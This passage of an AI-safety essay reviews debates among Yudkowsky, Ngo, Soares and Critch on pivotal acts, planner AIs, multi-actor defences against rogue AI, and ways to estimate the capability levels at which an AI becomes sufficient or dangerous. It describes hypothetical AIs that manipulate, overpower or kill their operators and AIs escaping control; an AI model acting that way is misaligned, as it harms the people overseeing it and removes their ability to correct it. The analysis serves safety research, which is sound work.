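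Yudkowsky describes a broken time machine that has no mind to show that the danger doesn't depend on anything like desires. The machine's outputs are the ones that will lead to the most paperclips. If killing the people nearby leads to more paperclips, the machine may produce outputs that kill them. Calling it a planner or an adviser wouldn't make it safer.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the dialogue, added that a plan can be frightening regardless of its source. He imagined a plan for a new company that succeeds almost every time someone follows it. Such a plan would need ways to deal with whatever went wrong, perhaps including superhumanly good methods for finding and exploiting competitors' psychological weaknesses. Its goal could be almost anything, and if the obstacles it covered included people trying to stop it, it would have ways to deal with them too.

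Ngo distinguished between finding a plan and wanting somebody to carry it out. He described an AI that takes any hypothetical situation and goal and returns a plan that would work there. Yudkowsky agreed that such a system makes sense and might be noticeably less dangerous. But training might not produce it, and a user could make it plan for the real world by entering a description of the real world as the hypothetical situation. If a plan would kill its readers in that hypothetical situation, it might also kill them in reality.

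Ngo's distinction probably matters most when people can understand the plan. A planner that doesn't care whether anyone follows its advice has no reason to hide a flaw, so a careful reader has a fair chance of finding it. A pivotal plan would be harder to check, since people need an AI for it only because they couldn't work it out themselves.

Ngo then asked whether developers could train an AI to spend 99% of its time on the problem and only 1% on how to manipulate the people carrying out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that 1% would be lethal in an AI that designs microscopic machines, because the AI must never complete a thought about how to kill its operators. On his view, the minimality principle would have to rule out some kinds of thought entirely, because making them rare wouldn't be enough.

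### Sharing the work among many actors

Critch thinks no single laboratory should attempt a pivotal act. In *Pivotal act intentions*, he argues that a laboratory planning to shut down its rivals by force would do harm long before it had an AGI. It would need to hire people willing to attack other companies' property, and they would probably distrust outsiders and eventually each other. Its rivals would be afraid and take more risks to finish first.

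He thinks humanity should be able to disable computers running an AI that has escaped control, but he doesn't want AGI laboratories to plan this. A laboratory will probably develop surprising abilities before AGI. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who might then help regulate the technology.

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* describes what many actors might achieve together. Some would make the internet and connected devices much more secure. Others would design, build and install equipment that uses electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AIs. Critch considers this safer than one laboratory acting alone, because the change would come in pieces and wouldn't look like an attempt to seize control. He doesn't claim that the actors would manage to coordinate.

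If Critch is right, there is no single sufficient level, because each organization's AI needs only enough ability for its own part of the work. A commenter on *Pivotal act intentions* argues that unlimited technical or political ability would make the other unnecessary, but that realistic plans need some of each, and more of one when they have less of the other. The least sufficient level of AI ability therefore depends on how much political support a plan has. An AI far too weak for a laboratory acting alone might be strong enough with the help of forty governments.

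This makes the stepwise procedure much harder to interpret. After a failure, the developer wouldn't know whether the AI was too weak or too few governments had cooperated. Raising the AI's ability might solve the problem in either case, but it could also take the AI past the danger threshold when a better treaty would have been enough.

Another commenter thinks people favor drastic action mainly because they doubt anyone can persuade governments to act. If they are right, the part of the curve that requires the least AI cannot be reached. Critch's demonstrations may also require a fairly dangerous AI, since a harmless one is unlikely to alarm officials.

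In the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky objected that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning all GPUs only because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer, what would happen to countries that refused, and whether superhuman AIs would have to rewrite the world's software. One reader replied that engineers can already build extremely secure systems without such AIs, by running code that nobody can change, accepting very little input, and using several computers that check one another.

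A second reader doubted that this would work for a system that detects rogue AIs, which would have to process a lot of complicated data with software that people keep updating. Someone could probably hack it. So ordinary engineering may be enough to protect a satellite, but detecting a clever AI on the internet may require another very capable AI.

Carlsmith's sweet spot depends on how many defensive tasks are like protecting the satellite. If defenders need an AI that is as good at finding flaws as an attacker's AI, the useful level is close to the dangerous one. Safety then depends largely on whether defenders get to use such an AI first.

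### Substitutes for trying the real task

A developer who can't attempt the real task repeatedly could rehearse parts of it. For example, the developer might have a system look for a rogue AI on a closed network before letting it search the internet. If the small task is part of the large one, a system that can't do the small task isn't ready for the large one, so rehearsal can give a lower bound on the sufficiency threshold.

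Success in rehearsal is less informative. Suppose a plan has 100 independent steps, and any failure ruins it. A system that completes each step 99% of the time will complete the plan only 37% of the time. To complete the plan 90% of the time, it must complete each step about 99.9% of the time. The developer would need about 3,000 rehearsals of a step without a failure to be 95% confident that the system was that reliable.

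Rehearsal also may not reveal the danger threshold. Yudkowsky points out that some options, such as overpowering the operators, may become realistic only when a system is strong enough to succeed. A weaker system's good behavior would then be poor evidence of what a stronger one would do with that option.

Scaling trends could help a developer predict the sufficiency threshold from weaker models. Suppose a model with a capability of 40 does the task 5% of the time, and one with a capability of 50 does it 20% of the time. The formula behind Ho and colleagues' capability scale then predicts a 90% success rate at about 73. But if the weaker model's true success rate were 2%, the prediction would be 64, and if it were 8%, the prediction would be 84. Such small errors in the measured rate are easy to make when successes are rare, and the resulting errors in the prediction could well exceed the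 gap between the two thresholds.

The method also needs weak models that sometimes succeed, so it can't be used directly on a task that nobody can attempt twice. The danger threshold is even harder to predict this way, because no developer can cause a series of small catastrophes to get data for the extrapolation.

Some forecasters have instead estimated how much computation AGI needs by comparing it with the human brain. In his later conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky objected that the comparison seems reasonable only because nobody knows how AGI will work. People know in detail how human bodies and current AIs use energy, and the amounts differ so much that neither would have been a good guide to the other.

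A proof could show that no system below a certain level can do the task. Such proofs exist for simple problems. For example, any method that sorts 1,000 items only by comparing them in pairs needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case. But the proof doesn't apply to methods that use other information, such as a program that sorts 1,000 numbers by their digits without comparing any two of them. Similarly, a proof about one kind of AI might not apply to another kind, or to the same kind with a new tool.

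Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have a proof of this sort. He says that every possible design has very few requirements in common, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build systems that nobody can build today. His predictions are about the designs that developers are likely to find first. In the minimality principle, too, "least" can only mean the least among designs that builders can find in the time they have. A builder whose system fails at 64 and succeeds at 128 has learned only about that design, but another design might need only 10. With rivals perhaps three months behind, the builder would have to decide how much of that time to spend looking for such a design.
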